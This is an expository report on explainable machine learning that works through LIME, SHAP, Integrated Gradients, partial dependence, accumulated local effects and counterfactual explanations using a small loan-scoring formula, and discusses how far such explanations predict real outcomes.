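# What machine learning explanations tell users and how far they predict consequences

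## Outputs, outcomes and the questions an explanation can answer

Explainable machine learning, also called explainable AI or XAI, is the field of research that tries to tell people why a machine learning model gave a particular answer. Lenders use machine learning models to screen applications, and hospitals use them to help read tissue slides. People who receive an answer often also want to know whether it is right or what will happen if they act on it, and an explanation of how the model works does not always help with that.

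### The model, its output and the outcome

A trained model is a function that takes facts about a case, called features, and returns a number, a label or a piece of text. Features might include age, income or blood pressure. The model's makers gather past cases with known outcomes, such as old loans with a record of who repaid, and a training procedure adjusts the function until its outputs fit those outcomes closely. For tables of data about people, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) writes the function as f: ℝᵈ → ℝ. The function takes a person x₀ with d features and returns one score or probability, f(x₀). A threshold t then turns the score into a yes or a no.

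Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give a loan example small enough to work by hand. Slightly adapted, it runs as follows. A lender scores each applicant by the formula

score = salary + 5 × bank balance

and grants a loan when the score reaches 225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. Her score is 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, and the lender refuses her.

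The score of 200,000 and the resulting refusal are the model's output. The outcome is what happens in the world, in this case whether the applicant would repay the money if given it. A claim about an outcome is a forecast. Some outputs, such as a repayment probability, serve as forecasts, but the output is still separate from the outcome, and one can change without the other. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) writes the output as Ŷ and the outcome as Y, and gives the example of a model that estimates from a patient's symptoms whether she has a disease. Suppressing her symptoms changes Ŷ but does not change whether she has the disease.

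The literature uses "output" and "outcome" carelessly. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, follow an earlier survey in using "outcome explanations" for explanations of a single model output. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, took a more useful vocabulary from the doctors and teachers they interviewed. If a system recommends 30 mg of penicillin, the doctor prescribes 50 mg and the patient's pain eases, then the recommendation is the output, the prescription is the decision and the reduced pain is the outcome. Output and decision coincide in the loan example because the lender acts on the score alone, but they usually differ in a hospital.

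### Four questions

In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) prefer to ask which specific questions a person can answer with an explanation. They think it is unhelpful to ask whether a model is "interpretable" or whether something counts as an "explanation". Their reason is that, mathematically, most explanation algorithms take a complicated function, a data point and sometimes a population, and return something much smaller, often a short list of numbers. That makes an explanation a summary statistic, like a mean. People accept that the mean of a set of incomes is useful for some purposes but can't show how skewed the incomes are.

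Users' questions about a model fall roughly into four types, which the rest of this report uses to test each kind of explanation.

- **Why this output?** This concerns the model and the case in hand.
- **What would the model return for another case?** This still concerns only the model. Anyone who can run it can check the answer.
- **Is this output right?** Here the model meets the world. Checking takes the true answer, or failing that a record of how often the model errs on similar cases.
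- **What will happen if I act?** This asks for a forecast under an intervention, an action that sets something in the world to a new value. An action can change what the model returns, or the outcome, or both.

Liao and Varshney describe a bank of more than 50 user questions, drawn from interviews with 20 designers who worked on 16 machine learning applications. Its nine categories include "why" and "why not", which ask for the reasons behind an output, and "what if", "how to be that" and "how to still be this", which ask how the model would treat an altered case. Another category, on performance, relates to whether outputs are right. The category closest to consequences covers what people can expect from the output or do with it.

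In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied the people such systems affect. They described one of two systems, an algorithm that estimates job-seekers' employment prospects or a health wristband for elderly care, to each of 24 people with little or no experience of AI. Participants could ask anything before voting on whether to adopt the system. The researchers counted 51 questions about errors, limitations and reliability and 31 about the features the system considers. Nine concerned the consequences of deployment, and six asked how the system would handle a particular case, sometimes the participant's own. These counts are weak evidence of how much people care about each topic, because the researchers handed out a list of questions written with expert users in mind halfway through, and questions about reliability appeared only after that.

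Consequences were much more prominent in the interviews by Mansi and colleagues, who showed nine doctors and five teachers a mock-up of a recommendation system. A recurring finding was that users want information to "predict or change the outcomes that could occur". One doctor wanted drug costs beside the recommendation, to judge whether a patient could keep affording the treatment. A teacher who read that a model was 95% accurate wondered what happened to the other 5%. Fourteen interviews cannot show how common such wishes are, but the participants were professionals imagining their own work, and they repeatedly thought about the patient or student as well as the model.

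*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) compared thirteen earlier surveys of explainable AI and found that most deal with explaining model outputs. A few cover the training data, and fewer still cover the quality of the results.

An explanation may not be the best evidence of whether an output is right. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, report the view of 37 experts whom the European cancer society ESMO convened on AI-based biomarkers. The panel classed performance, generalizability and sound ground truth (reliable correct answers to test against) as essential, and explainability as recommended. On that view, a tool that has performed well enough in trials can be used without an explanation of each output. Innani and colleagues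 want somewhat more than a good trial record, especially for high-stakes decisions and when a tool is new.

### How surveys sort the methods

Surveys of the field sort explanation methods by a handful of distinctions.

The oldest distinction is between models that are interpretable by design and post hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces for an existing model. *From Features to Actions* (2026) gives linear models and decision trees as examples of interpretable models. The lender's formula is a linear model, so a user can see how it works by reading it. SHAP is a post hoc method that gives each feature a number for its contribution to an output, which makes it a feature attribution method. Liao and Varshney note that opaque models tend to perform better in many tasks, but that interpretable ones can match them where the data are well structured and the features meaningful.

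An explanation can also be local or global. A local explanation covers one case, as in "with $5,000 more in the bank, you would have got the loan". A global explanation covers the model's behaviour in general. One way to make one is to train a small decision tree to imitate a large model and show people the tree.

Explanation methods also differ in the access they require. A model-agnostic method only needs to send inputs to the model and see its outputs. LIME, for example, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the model, and fits a simple linear model to the results. A model-specific method such as Integrated Gradients needs access to the network itself, because it computes the rates at which the network's output changes as its inputs change. A hospital that can only query a vendor's product can use LIME on it but not Integrated Gradients.

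*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) separates methods that describe a model's behaviour from methods that describe its internals. Counterfactual explanations are behavioural, since they state a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Circuit tracing describes internals, since it looks for the parts of a neural network that carry out a given computation. This distinction is separate from whether a method needs access to the internals. Integrated Gradients needs that access, but Dhar and colleagues class it as behavioural because it reports only how much each input mattered.

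Innani and colleagues treat stage, access and scope as independent, although most methods in their own field are post hoc, model-specific and local. The labels are less strict than the scheme suggests. Dhar and colleagues give SHAP as an example of a global method, but SHAP first produces values for single cases, which an analyst can then pool. *From Features to Actions* points out that SHAP has both model-agnostic and model-specific versions.

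All of these distinctions describe how an explanation relates to a model, so a method in any of these categories can still have no bearing on outcomes. *FADO* (2026) also explicitly distinguishes predictive attribution, which identifies the features a model uses, from causal attribution, which identifies the features a person should intervene on.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can also be false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two standards that people often confuse: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model arrived at its output, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

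The loan formula shows how an explanation's plausibility can differ from its faithfulness. If the lender tells the applicant that it refused her because her employment history looks unstable, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because employment history is not among the formula's features. An explanation that a dollar in the bank counts five times as much as a dollar of salary would be faithful, but a loan officer might well find it absurd.

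Jacovi and Goldberg invented an example to show that a useful explanation can be unfaithful. A system highlights the words in a text that supposedly drove a model's output, but it actually picks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and discard the silly ones, so they make better decisions even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Better decisions therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful, and neither does people's judgment that it is reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness to exclude both.

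Language models have made the problem more pressing because they are best at producing fluent text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that an explanation can be coherent and persuasive but still miss the computations that influenced the output. It adds that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they have to use proxies based on different assumptions. One common proxy is to delete the words an explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes.

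Choosing a model that is interpretable by design does not guarantee faithful explanations either. Innani and colleagues list attention weights, which set how much each part of the input counts in some networks, among the explanations that form part of a model's own computation. Jacovi and Goldberg cite several studies that cast doubt on whether attention weights are faithful, and conclude that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs to be verified. They also doubt that perfect faithfulness is attainable for complex models. An explanation only approximates the model's reasoning, so it will be inaccurate for some inputs. They prefer to measure how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs, and then judge whether that is enough for the intended use.

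### Four questions put to the loan formula

These concerns don't apply to the lender's formula, because the formula is the whole model. Showing it to the applicant gives her a completely faithful explanation.

The explanation shows the applicant why she got this output. Her salary contributed 75,000 and her balance 125,000, and the total fell 25,000 short. How much of the shortfall is due to each feature is harder to determine, because it depends on whom she is compared with. The explanation also shows what the lender's model would return for anyone else. An applicant with a salary of $60,000 and a balance of $35,000 scores 235,000 and gets the loan. At her own salary, she would have needed a balance of at least $30,000.

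If a right refusal means refusing someone who would have defaulted, the applicant can't tell from the formula whether hers was right, although she can check the addition. The example Karimi and colleagues published doesn't show this either, because their predictor returns eligibility for a loan and does not involve repayment. To judge its refusals, the lender would need records of whether past borrowers with similar scores repaid their loans. Because it refused this applicant, it will never learn whether she would have repaid.

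She also can't work out from the formula what will happen if she acts. Suppose she finds a job that pays $85,000. Putting the new salary into the formula gives 210,000, which is still a refusal. But people who earn more can usually save more, so her balance will probably have risen too by the time she reapplies, and she can't use the formula to predict by how much. Or suppose she borrows $5,000 from her brother and leaves it in her account. Her score is now exactly 225,000 and the lender grants the loan, but she owes $5,000 more and is no better able to repay her debts.

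## Feature attributions and effect curves

A lender with a two-feature formula can show it to the applicant. Nobody can read a neural network or a thousand decision trees that way, so analysts commonly use two kinds of summary. Feature attributions break down one output by feature, and effect curves show how the output varies with one feature, such as salary, across many cases.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a linear model that only has to be accurate near a single case.

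Suppose the case is an online post and the model sorts posts by topic. LIME first describes the post in terms a person can read, here the list of words it contains. The altered copies that it runs through the model have random words deleted. Each copy z gets a weight according to its closeness to the original x:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance and σ is a width that the analyst chooses. Finally, LIME fits a linear model g, using at most a set number of words, to minimize the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))². The coefficients of g are the explanation.

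For the refused loan applicant, LIME would vary her salary and bank balance and collect the resulting scores. The lender's formula is linear, so an exact fit would recover it, with a coefficient of 1 for salary and 5 for balance. A LIME coefficient of 5 means the output rises by about 5 for each extra unit of the feature in cases close to this one.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one output picked out the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The model had learned a quirk of the dataset, and its accuracy would not have carried over to posts from elsewhere. Explaining why the model gave one output thus also helped readers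 judge whether its outputs were likely to be right, but only because they knew that "Posting" is irrelevant to religion.

The method fails where the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, because no linear model will fit there. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. The readable description can also be unable to express what the model relies on. For example, an explanation based on which image patches are present can't show that a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

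### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017) present SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP divides the difference between a model's actual output and a reference output among the features. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

The features are the players. For any group, or coalition, S of features, let v(S) be the output one would expect knowing only the features in S. Adding feature j to the coalition changes this expectation by v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S). The size of the change can depend on which features are already in, so the Shapley value averages over every order in which the features could join:

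φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out j. The first bracket is the share of the M! possible orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before j.

The loan example has two features, so there are two possible orders. It also needs a baseline, the case or population that stands in for "not knowing" a feature. Here the baseline is an invented applicant with a salary of $90,000 and a balance of $30,000, whose score is 90,000 + 5 × 30,000 = 240,000. Swapping in the refused applicant's salary of $75,000 lowers the score to 225,000, and then swapping in her balance of $25,000 lowers it to 200,000. In the other order, the balance lowers the score from 240,000 to 215,000, and the salary then lowers it to 200,000. In both orders, salary accounts for −15,000 and balance for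 −25,000, which add up to the −40,000 difference between her score and the baseline.

The two orders agree because the formula is linear. For any linear model whose features SHAP treats as independent, Lundberg and Lee show that the attribution is just the feature's coefficient times its distance from the baseline average, wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]). The baseline therefore matters as much as the model does:

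| Baseline applicant | Baseline score | Salary | Balance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 salary, $30,000 balance | 240,000 | −15,000 | −25,000 | −40,000 |
| $60,000 salary, $35,000 balance | 235,000 | +15,000 | −50,000 | −35,000 |
| $75,000 salary, $30,000 balance | 225,000 | 0 | −25,000 | −25,000 |
| No salary, no balance | 0 | +75,000 | +125,000 | +200,000 |

Every row is a correct account of the same score from the same formula. Her salary counts against her in the first row, for her in the second and not at all in the third. A SHAP value of −15,000 for salary means that replacing the baseline's salary with hers lowers the output by 15,000 on average, across all the orders in which the features can be swapped. An applicant who receives the number without the baseline can't tell what it means. In practice the baseline is usually a sample of the training data, so SHAP compares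 her with many people at once.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy all three of their conditions. The attributions must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But the proof takes v(S) as given, and there are two common ways to define it. Suppose an analyst knows the applicant's salary and wants the expected score. The analyst can fill in the balances of people who earn about $75,000, or the balances of everyone in the sample. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP the first way and often approximate it the second. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, note that most software uses the second. They also cite earlier findings that the first can give a large attribution to a feature the model ignores, which can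 happen when that feature is correlated with one the model uses.

Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows, because 30 features form more than a billion coalitions. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, samples coalitions and estimates Shapley values with a weighted linear regression. It is LIME's procedure with a particular set of weights, which are largest for coalitions that contain almost none or almost all of the features.

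### Integrated Gradients

A neural network's gradient is the rate at which its output changes as each input changes, and the gradient at the case being explained can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

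Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the case x:

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xⱼ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. Its average is one half, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral well enough. For images, the usual baseline is a black image.

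An Integrated Gradients value is the total amount a feature adds to the output as the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case. For the loan formula, the gradients are 1 and 5 everywhere, so with the first baseline the method gives −15,000 and −25,000, the same values as SHAP.

With other models, the two methods can differ even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x₁, x₂), which could describe a lender that offers the smaller of the amount an applicant's income supports and the amount her collateral covers. Suppose her income supports $100,000, her collateral covers $300,000, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole offer to income, because income is the tighter limit all along the line from the baseline to her values. SHAP attributes half to each feature, because whichever is added second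 raises the offer from zero to $100,000. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

The straight-line path from the baseline to the input is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it as the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out that other paths keep the remaining properties, including that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline.

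### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

Effect curves describe the model across a population. To draw a partial dependence curve for salary, an analyst sets everyone's salary to $40,000, leaves their other features alone, runs the model on all of them and averages the outputs. Repeating this at $50,000, $60,000 and so on gives the curve:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, the other features of person i)

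Each point is the average output the model would return if everyone in the sample had that salary and kept everything else.

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) describes what goes wrong when features depend on each other. Setting everyone's salary to $20,000 creates some people with small salaries and very large bank balances. The training data may contain nobody like that, and a flexible model's output for them can be almost anything. Averaging only over people who earn about $20,000 avoids this problem but mixes the effect of salary with the effects of features correlated with it. Suppose that among the lender's applicants each extra $10,000 of salary goes with an extra $2,000 in the bank. A curve of those averages would rise by 10,000 + 5 × 2,000 = 20,000 points for each $10,000 of salary, and half of that rise would come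 from the bank balance.

Apley's alternative is the accumulated local effects curve, or ALE. The analyst cuts the salary range into narrow intervals. For each person in an interval, the analyst moves the salary from the interval's lower edge to its upper edge, holds the other features fixed and records the change in output. The average change in each interval is the local effect, and adding these up from the lowest interval gives the curve, which the analyst then shifts so that its mean is zero:

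ALEⱼ(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, others of i) − f(zₖ₋₁, others of i) ] − constant

The first sum covers the intervals up to v, the second covers the nₖ people in interval k, and zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are that interval's edges. Between two salaries, an ALE curve rises by the sum of the average changes in output over many small steps, each measured on people who already earn about that much. For the loan formula, the ALE curve rises by 10,000 points per $10,000 of salary. The partial dependence curve does too, because a linear formula gives sensible outputs even for combinations of inputs that no real person has.

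Apley simulated 200 cases with two nearly equal features and a true response of x₁ + x₂², then fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves. The partial dependence curve for x₁ was much too high at low values of x₁ because it used the tree's predictions for cases with low x₁ and high x₂, which didn't occur in the data. The ALE curve was close to the true effect. When he repeated a noisy version of the experiment 50 times with neural networks, many of the partial dependence curves were useless, while the ALE curves were again close to the true effect.

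Neither curve shows interactions well, where one feature's effect depends on another's value. Take f = x₁ × x₂, where both features are centred on zero, have unit variance and follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat at zero, although x₁ affects f whenever x₂ is not zero. The ALE curve is the parabola ρ(x₁² − 1). Apley thinks it makes little practical difference which curve is better, since a reader needs a plot of both features together.

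### Why the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several explanation methods to the same output, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs. One recalled a refused loan for which one explanation showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it counting toward approval.

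Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. One of them, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. They applied the measures to six methods, four datasets and eight models and found frequent disagreement. Then they showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

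*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the methods often compute different quantities, so much of this disagreement is to be expected. Even the loan formula can produce a conflict. LIME's coefficients are 1 for salary and 5 for balance, which ranks balance first. Against a baseline applicant with a salary of $40,000 and a balance of $30,000, SHAP gives salary +35,000 and balance −25,000, which ranks salary first. Both are right, because LIME's coefficients are rates of change and SHAP's values are contributions to a difference from the baseline. On this argument, a disagreement indicates a fault only if the methods share a baseline, a path, a definition of v(S) and a way of altering the inputs. A user with two conflicting bar charts rarely knows whether they do.

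A single method can also rank features differently from one run to the next. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared five runs of Kernel SHAP on the same cases and the same neural network. On the GMSC dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs, and better sampling of the background cases reduced this only to 32.0%. On two other datasets, the usual top feature stayed first in about 96% of runs, so the instability depends heavily on the data. It is most likely when several features have nearly equal attributions.

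*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that grouping numeric features into ranges before training left the model's accuracy unchanged but moved Kernel SHAP's values by up to 59 times the method's own sampling noise. The ranking was stable, with the same top three features throughout. A stable ranking is enough for a developer who wants a shortlist of features to look into, but not for someone who has to tell an applicant whether her age mattered a lot or a little.

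More computing would remove the sampling noise, but not the obstacle identified in *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026). The paper proves that when features are collinear, meaning that they move closely together, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### What an attribution reveals about nearby cases

Users often take a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero attribution to mean that the feature doesn't matter. Both are claims about the model's output for another case. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that neither conclusion follows from the attributions given by a large group of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

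Two properties define this group of methods. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline, f(x) − E[f(X)]. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. For such a model, the two properties together fix each feature's attribution at fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]. This attribution compares the function's value at the case with its average over the baseline, so it doesn't depend on whether the function is rising or falling at the case.

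Even with a single feature, the attribution does not determine how the output responds when the feature changes. Let f(x) = x up to x = 2 and f(x) = 4 − x beyond. The output is 1 at x = 3 and 0 at the baseline x = 0, so the attribution must be the difference, +1. Yet raising x from 3 to 3.5 lowers the output from 1 to 0.5. The attribution at x = 3 is also +1 for x/3, which is still rising there, and for a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If the function instead peaks at x = 1.5 and then falls as 3 − x, the attribution at x = 3 is zero even though the output is falling.

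The general theorem assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of the case the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any given way near the case and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the case and any attribution value, the class contains a model that has both. The proof keeps the function fixed near the case and attaches a straight piece further out, where some of the baseline lies. Changing the slope of that piece changes the baseline average, so the slope can be chosen to give the required attribution.

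Now suppose a user wants to know whether the output is rising or falling, and applies some rule to the attribution. Call the rule's worst-case chance of being right about rising models its specificity and its worst-case chance of being right about falling models its sensitivity. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores one half on both, which already reaches this limit, so no rule based on the attribution alone is guaranteed to do better.

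This result describes the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for the models that real training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues examined this possibility in two ways. First, they calculated the average case for a simple family of functions, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 is opposite to the direction of the function at least a quarter of the time.

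They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one about credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and took 20 test cases. For each feature they examined, they raised and lowered its value by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising or lowering the feature would be better for the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but not reliably, and on images every method was close to guessing. Changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients also changed its results, and users had no way to know in advance which baseline to pick.

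Bilodeau and colleagues quote a cancer trial study in which researchers made this mistake. The researchers concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. That inference isn't valid in general.

The theorem has limits. If the model is linear, dividing each attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline gives its coefficient. In the loan example, −15,000 / −15,000 = 1 and −25,000 / −5,000 = 5, so an applicant who knows the baseline and that the formula is linear can reconstruct the formula. For very small changes, the plain gradient is reliable, as its definition implies, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still fail because they depend on a distant baseline. The theorem doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients, since they aren't complete.

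Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users who want to know what happens when a feature changes should change it and run the model again. They calculate how many runs this takes for a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs. Testing whether a 5% change in ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, can move the output by more than 1% takes about 20,000 runs. This test detects a sensitive model over 90% of the time and never wrongly flags an insensitive one. By their formula, a single feature needs only about five runs, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. The method also requires access to the model, which a bank's developers have but its applicants usually don't.

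### Rebuilding a model's outputs from its explanations

If attributions and curves describe how a model uses its features, it should be possible to reconstruct the model's outputs from them. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) uses this idea to test explanation methods. The test is automated and related to simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output with the help of an explanation.

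For partial dependence and ALE, Selbæk and Hammer read each feature's effect off its curve and add the readings to the average output. SHAP and LIME produce separate attributions for each case, so they first turn these into curves by sorting the training cases by a feature's value, dividing them into 20 groups and averaging the attributions in each group. They adjust only the overall level to fit the model. They then compare the rebuilt outputs with the real ones on new cases. The score is R², where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no better than always guessing the average output, and a negative value is worse than that.

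They used 13 real datasets, 9 synthetic designs and four model families: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. The table shows the averages on the real data. For the "shuffled" column, they scrambled each curve so that the effects kept their sizes but were assigned to the wrong feature values. For the "rescaled" column, they used regression to fit one multiplier per curve.

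| Method | As produced | Shuffled | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

The sharp drop in scores after shuffling shows that the test is sensitive to the content of an explanation. LIME scores low partly because its fitting procedure shrinks the coefficients, and rescaling them recovers much of the loss. The difference between ALE and partial dependence is too small to be meaningful.

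SHAP's lead depends on the data. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible summary of a model among all sums of one-feature functions. Whatever that sum misses is interaction between features. Consistent with this, SHAP never beat partial dependence on the five synthetic designs with independent features, and trailed it by 0.005 on average. On the real datasets, where features depend on each other, SHAP won on 12 of 13, by 0.096 on average. The likely reason, given by Apley, is that partial dependence uses the model's predictions for cases that don't occur. In the synthetic designs, the distortion grew with the correlation between features. At a correlation of 0.85, rescaling the partial dependence curves improved the neural network's score by 59% but the random forest's by only 3.9%. Selbæk and Hammer suspect,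 but have not tested, that the predictions of smooth models stray further than those of tree models outside the data. They also excluded one real dataset on which partial dependence had failed so badly with one model that it dominated the averages, so the published scores somewhat overstate how well partial dependence performs.

SHAP's score near 0.8 is compatible with the near-random guessing that Bilodeau and colleagues found, because the two tests start from different information. Bilodeau's user has the attributions for one case, whereas Selbæk and Hammer pool attributions from many cases and line them up by feature value. For the function that climbs to 2 and then falls, the attributions at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 2, 1 and 0. Someone who sees only the third can't tell that the output is falling at 3, which is clear from all four together. Getting the general level of the output right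 across a population also raises the score, and is easier than getting the direction right at every point. A developer who plots thousands of SHAP values can therefore learn a good deal about the model that an applicant with a single list of them can't.

The rebuilt outputs also did fairly well at the model's original task. Selbæk and Hammer measured this by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The predictor made from SHAP values reached 0.895, against 0.917 for the original models and 0.900 for an additive model trained directly on the data. So predicting from the explanations worked about as well as training an additive model without the black box. The original models' advantage presumably came from interactions between features, which one-feature curves can't express.

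Researchers also score explanations with ready-made quality metrics. Selbæk and Hammer tested whether six of these, including their own, could distinguish a good explanation from a damaged one. They added increasing amounts of noise to each explanation, made a shuffled version, and counted how often each metric rated the original as better. Faithfulness correlation, which replaces groups of features with average values and checks whether the output changes as the attributions imply, did so 98.0% of the time. The figure was 96.7% for Selbæk and Hammer's own metric, a difference too small to separate the two, and 95.8% for a metric of how stable an explanation is under small changes to the input.

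Infidelity, which is also meant to measure faithfulness, worked when the damage was noise but gave the intact explanation a better score than the shuffled one only 34.7% of the time. Complexity and sparseness did worse than chance at every level of damage, averaging 32.4% and 34.6%. Both give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features, and noise tends to make an explanation look more concentrated by inflating one feature at random.

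## Counterfactuals, similar cases and rules

Attributions and effect curves describe a model with numbers for each feature. Other explanations describe it with a changed version of the applicant that would have got the loan, past applicants who resemble her, or a rule that covers her and many other people.

### The nearest input that flips the output

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned score p because certain features had certain values, and that it would have returned p′ if those features had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the values change as little as possible.

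Training adjusts a model until it fits the data. The search for a counterfactual keeps the model fixed and adjusts the input x′ instead, so as to minimize

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the output the person wanted, and d measures how far x′ is from the real case x. The search raises λ step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′. For a model that returns only yes or no, Karimi and colleagues state the problem more simply as finding the x′ closest to x that gets the other answer, considering only plausible people if necessary.

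The refused applicant earns $75,000, has $25,000 in the bank and is 25,000 points short of approval. A balance of $30,000 or a salary of $100,000 would have been enough. So would any combination in which the extra salary plus five times the extra balance equals $25,000, such as a salary of $85,000 with a balance of $28,000. All of these statements are true, and which one is selected as the explanation depends on the distance d.

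Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by its feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much people typically differ on that feature, and adding up the results. If the MAD is $10,000 for both features, the higher balance comes to 0.5 and the higher salary to 2.5, so the explanation uses the balance. If the MAD is $30,000 for salaries and $4,000 for balances, the salary comes to 0.83 and the balance to 1.25, so the explanation uses the salary. Minimizing straight-line distance in dollars would instead change both, adding $962 to the salary and $4,808 to the balance. Wachter and colleagues prefer sums of absolute changes because minimizing them tends to change few features, which makes the explanation easier to follow.

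They showed how much the choice of distance measure matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam score. For each student, they asked what input values would have produced an average prediction. They used squared distance, first in raw units and then scaled by each feature's spread.

| Student | Raw units | Scaled |
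|---|---|---|
| White, GPA 3.1, exam 39.0 | GPA 1.5, exam 38.4 | GPA 3.0, exam 34.0 |
| White, GPA 3.7, exam 48.0 | GPA −1.6, exam 45.9 | GPA 3.5, exam 33.1 |
| Black, GPA 3.3, exam 28.0 | White, GPA 5.3, exam 28.9 | White, GPA 3.4, exam 33.4 |

A search for counterfactuals can return impossible cases, such as a GPA of −1.6, so many methods restrict it to plausible ones. On images, the same search can find changes too small for a person to see.

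The counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, which is evidence that the network's output depended on it. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual leaving race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the output depends on.

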